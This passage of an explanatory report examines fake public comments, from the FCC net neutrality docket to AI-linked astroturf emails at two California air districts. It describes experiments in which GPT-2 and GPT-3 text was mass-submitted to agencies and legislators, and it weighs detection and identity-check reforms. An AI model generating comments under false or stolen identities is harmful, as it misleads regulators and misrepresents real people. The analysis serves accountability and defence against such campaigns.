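By setting aside every comment that merely stated a preference, the FCC kept the fake comments from influencing the order, but it also disregarded real people's brief statements of preference.

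### What the courts did with the repeal

More than 20 states joined Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, and other groups and companies in challenging the order. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided *Mozilla v. FCC* on 1 October 2019. It declined to strike down the whole order, according to Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019). The court accepted the move to Title I because the Supreme Court had held in 2005 that the statute was ambiguous enough to let the FCC choose how to classify internet service.

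Two of the three judges followed that precedent reluctantly, writing that they were "deeply concerned that the result is unhinged" from how broadband now works. Free Press' *Court Defers to FCC on Dismantling Net Neutrality for Now* (2019) emphasised that warning and the part of the case the FCC lost. The court struck down the FCC's attempt to stop states from making their own net neutrality rules. It also told the FCC to reconsider the repeal's effects, including those on public safety and subsidised service for low-income people.

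The fake comments do not appear to have played any part in the ruling. The court spent 27 of its 146 pages on the FCC's economic analysis, according to Ellig's *Implications of Mozilla for Agency Economic Analysis*, and most of the other main issues concerned the reading of statutes. The challengers did raise a dispute about the record, but it concerned complaints from real consumers, which they said the FCC had wrongly excluded (Free Press, *Net Neutrality Joint Reply Brief*, 2018). The industry addressed complaints and comments together in USTelecom's *Mozilla v. FCC Intervenor Brief* (2018), in arguing that the commission had considered every important factor.

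The challengers would have struggled to use the fake comments, because the FCC had said it did not rely on the suspect ones. James's findings might have embarrassed the commission, but they came 19 months after the ruling and concerned the contractors' conduct rather than the commissioners' reasoning.

In October 2020 the FCC considered the issues the court had sent back and voted three to two to keep the repeal. After Rosenworcel became chairwoman, the commission returned broadband to Title II in 2024 and restored the net neutrality rules, but another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, struck them down in January 2025. By then the Supreme Court had ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, a practice that had helped the FCC defend its repeal in 2019. The Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself and decided that broadband was an information service.

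That ruling left the United States without federal rules against blocking or slowing internet traffic or charging for priority. States can still make their own rules under the 2019 decision, as California did in 2018.

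## Automated comments from the student's filing to AI-written messages

A 19-year-old college student in California produced most of the fake comments opposing the repeal. He submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality, nearly as many as all the industry's contractors produced on the other side. He used automated software and invented identities, according to The Daily Beast's *NY AG Letitia James Says FCC Got 22 Million Comments*. His comments are probably the nearly eight million from fake email addresses that Rosenworcel mentioned in 2018.

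James announced no penalty against the student, and all six of her settlements were with marketing firms. New York's case against those firms would have been hard to adapt to him. Schneiderman had based the investigation on the misuse of New Yorkers' identities, but the student had invented his commenters. The two state laws that James's office used against Fluent concern fraud in business and deception of consumers, and the student was neither running a business nor selling anything. He may still have broken the federal law against false statements to agencies, but only federal prosecutors could have charged him with that.

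Either kind of fake comment can mislead an agency about how many people hold a view. Using a real person's name also attributes to them an opinion they may not hold, in a public file that the FCC refused to correct. Comments from invented people are easier to detect. If the FCC had compared names and addresses with a public database, it would probably have flagged most of the student's comments and hardly any of the industry's.

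According to Arbel, investigators never found out who sent the other 1.6 million fake comments supporting net neutrality, which James's office called a "distinct group". The foreign mailing addresses on many of them are weak evidence of a foreign campaign, since a program can fill in any address.

### What changes when a language model writes each message

Repetition made many of the fake comments in 2017 detectable. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, 6 per cent of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38 per cent of all submissions. Even the industry campaign's more varied comments shared a template, which Kao found by lining up their sentences. A language model can write every comment from scratch. Clustering software might still group those comments by argument, but the groups would also include genuine comments that make the same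 argument.

If the lead generators had used a language model to write the comments, other evidence would have remained. The people they named would still not have agreed to comment, and phoning them would have revealed this. BuzzFeed News matched the email addresses in Media Bridge's comments to a single data breach without relying on the comments' wording.

Researchers began testing AI-written messages on government offices in 2019, when the models were far weaker than today's. Idaho was then seeking federal permission to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss trained the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 other states. He replaced the names of those states, their cities and their governors with Idaho's.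 The model generated 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000 and kept the 1,001 most coherent and relevant.

A program on Weiss's laptop then submitted the comments over four days. The federal website stopped accepting connections from his university's internet address after 897 comments, so the program sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. His 1,001 comments made up 55 per cent of the 1,810 in the docket, and he estimated that they cost him under $100. He told the agency what he had done as soon as the comment period closed and withdrew them all.

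Weiss also tested whether people could recognise his machine-written comments. He recruited judges online and kept the 108 who could pick out the most obvious machine-written examples. Each judged 20 comments drawn from a pool of 50 by the model and 50 by other commenters. They were right 49.63 per cent of the time, no better than chance. They recognised only 31 per cent of the model's comments, mostly because they tended to assume a person had written each comment.

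This was a somewhat easy test for the model. Weiss had discarded about half of the comments he read, and the judges, who weren't officials who knew Medicaid, spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each. But some of the comments would have been a problem even for a careful official. One was written as if by a social worker with more than 35 years' experience in Idaho, and another as if by a parent struggling with Medicaid paperwork. An agency that ignores the number of comments still has to consider evidence like this. According to Weiss, courts had already blocked similar plans in three states because officials had not properly considered comments about the harm the plans would do.

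Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested how legislators, rather than agencies, respond to AI-written messages. In 2020 they had students write letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on the letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates for those written by students and those written by GPT-3.

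Legislators' reply rates to the two sets of emails differed by only 2 per cent overall. The rates were almost the same on gun control and health, and slightly lower for GPT-3 on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A reply does not prove that anyone believed the email, since some offices try to answer everything. Some legislators did notice mistakes, such as an email from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father.

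Kreps and Kriner hoped that software would help, and cited research in which it identified machine-written text with close to 90 per cent accuracy. That would not be good enough for a docket like the FCC's. If a detector wrongly flagged one genuine comment in ten, it would have flagged about 400,000 of the roughly 4 million comments that New York did not count as fake. Even an accurate detector would flag genuine comments from people who had asked a chatbot to put their views into better English, and would miss fake ones, such as form letters written by a person and sent under stolen names.

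### The emails to the South Coast air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules to encourage a switch from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. The rules would have set targets for heat pump sales and charged manufacturers a fee for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. It usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. The board rejected them seven to five.

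The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The Los Angeles Times revealed its role in February 2026, in a story that GovTech reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

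CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4 per cent of them sent an email, which is plausible for a petition that takes a few clicks. The district's staff had doubts. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several others came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Neither proves fraud, because a careless campaign can send a form letter to the wrong official, and a platform may use one address to send messages for many real people.

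The district's staff contacted 172 of the people named on the emails and received five replies. Two people confirmed sending an email, and three said they knew nothing about it. The three denials are a good reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence about the other 20,000 emails. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. They probably weren't random, since people who discover that someone has used their name have more reason to reply. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion.

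It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. Clevinger told Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign, although the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The headline on GovTech's reprint calls the comments "AI-generated", but the story says the role of AI is unclear. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the district found the emails' language patterns and metadata suspicious but did not conclude that AI had written the emails.

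The emails may have mattered more than the fake comments did at the FCC, where Pai already had the votes. Sources inside the district told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said the same in a sponsored article, where he had good reason to exaggerate. The board was also under pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules, and from the US Attorney in Los Angeles, who had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

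### The Speak4 emails in the Bay Area

A smaller campaign in northern California left better evidence of impersonation. Board members of the Bay Area Air District received emails urging more study of the economic effects of the district's rules, which include a plan to phase out gas water heaters. The emails went directly to board members, so the public could not see them until the Energy and Policy Institute, a group that monitors the fossil fuel industry, obtained 85 of them through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least 10 people who had not agreed to the emails sent in their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter." Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026) reports these findings.

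The Common Sense Coalition, organised by the Bay Area Council, a business group, had sent the emails through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. The coalition says its campaign did not use AI, and the Los Angeles Times corrected a commentary that had said it did (Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*).

Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that Chevron had given the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council would not say what the money was for. The payment is weak evidence that Chevron funded those emails, because the Chronicle had published its findings in March, before that quarter began. In the spring, the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year.

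In February 2026, environmental groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate CiviClick's campaign (Sierra Club's *Advocates Call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026)). Bay Area groups made a similar request about Speak4 in March. Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun. On 18 March, 22 state and local elected officials asked Bonta and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. An investigator could subpoena each company's records of when and how people agreed to the messages, which would provide more evidence than unanswered emails to the supposed senders.

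### How New York's proposed reforms would have worked

Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* quotes four reforms proposed in James's 2021 report. The report asked advocacy groups to make sure they had valid consent before sending a message in someone's name. This addresses the main fault in the industry's campaign and the main allegation in both Californian cases. But the broadband industry's organisers already had their contractors' assurances of consent. To be effective, the rule would have to require evidence that others can check, such as a confirmation from the person's own email account. It would not have stopped the student, who used made-up names and so had nobody to ask for consent.

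The report also recommended that agencies and legislatures hold advocacy groups and their vendors more accountable for what they submit. An agency could require anyone who files comments in bulk to identify the client, keep proof of consent and produce it on request. With such a rule, the district in Los Angeles might have established within days what it still could not establish a year later. The rule would be harder to enforce in the Bay Area, where the messages went to board members' inboxes instead of through a filing system where the agency could set conditions.

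The third proposal was for stronger laws against deceptive and unauthorised comments, and California has now passed one. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026 and later cited both air district campaigns to support it. The Assembly approved it 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) says public comments at local meetings "must come from real people, not AI bots".

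Under the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" entitled to take part in various public proceedings. People may still use AI for their own comments if they do not send far more than an ordinary person would. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted an agency, but the section containing this ban sets no penalty.

The ban's larger weakness is that it applies only to AI. If CiviClick and the Common Sense Coalition are telling the truth about their campaigns, the ban would not cover those campaigns even if every name were false. It also would not clearly have covered the broadband campaign, whose contractors needed only a template and a stolen list. A ban on filing comments in people's names without their consent, by any means, would have covered all of these. California's older law on bots does not cover them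 either, because it concerns commercial transactions and elections.

SB 1159 also lets agencies use certain tools to check for AI. A state law requires AI developers to provide such tools, but it covered audio, images and video, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1159* (2026). The analysis does not mention text. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition opposed the bill, arguing that it would hinder public participation without doing much about fraud.

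Finally, James proposed technical safeguards against unauthorised bulk filing. Weiss recommended CAPTCHAs as a quick first step, but acknowledged that programmers regularly find ways around them. A CAPTCHA on the FCC's web form might have slowed the student if he used the form, but it would not have affected Media Bridge, which used the FCC's own bulk upload.

Weiss's other suggestion was for the website to send a code to the commenter's email address or phone, and to count the comment only after the person entered the code. This would have worked better against the industry campaign, because Media Bridge's upload contained email addresses from a data breach, and the codes would have gone to the people whose names it was using. A contractor could have substituted its own addresses, but it would have needed more than a million. The student might have managed this more easily, because he invented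 his commenters and could have given them addresses that his software controlled.

Agencies have been slow to adopt such measures. In June 2026, a year after its vote, the South Coast district was still considering whether to require human verification for every comment. Ohio's regulators have done little about apparently fake comments on energy projects, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

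### What identity checks cost genuine commenters

One reason for caution is that every check also turns away some real people. CAPTCHAs are difficult for some people with disabilities and for inexperienced computer users. Blocking foreign internet addresses would exclude members of the armed forces stationed abroad, and limiting the number of comments from one internet address could penalise an advocacy group whose members file from the same building. A confirmation code is less trouble, but it requires an email account or a phone and a willingness to give the email address or phone number to the government.

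Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant quoted in Planning Magazine, says online comments have allowed more carers, shift workers and people with limited mobility to take part. She worries that people won't comment if they fear an agency might leak their information, and suggests asking for something small, such as a ZIP code. But fraudsters could provide one as easily as residents could. The broadband industry's contractors had complete postal addresses for the people they impersonated.

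People who need anonymity would lose the most. An employee may want to tell a regulator about her own company, or a tenant about his landlord, and federal law does not require either to give a name. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that agencies could verify people's identities, then let them comment anonymously. This would keep their names out of the public docket, but the employee would still have to trust the agency not to reveal her identity to her employer.

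Agencies could limit the damage by asking for proof of identity only when it matters who the commenter is. They don't need to check who sent a legal argument, but an agency that plans to rely on a social worker's account of what happened to her clients could reasonably call her first.
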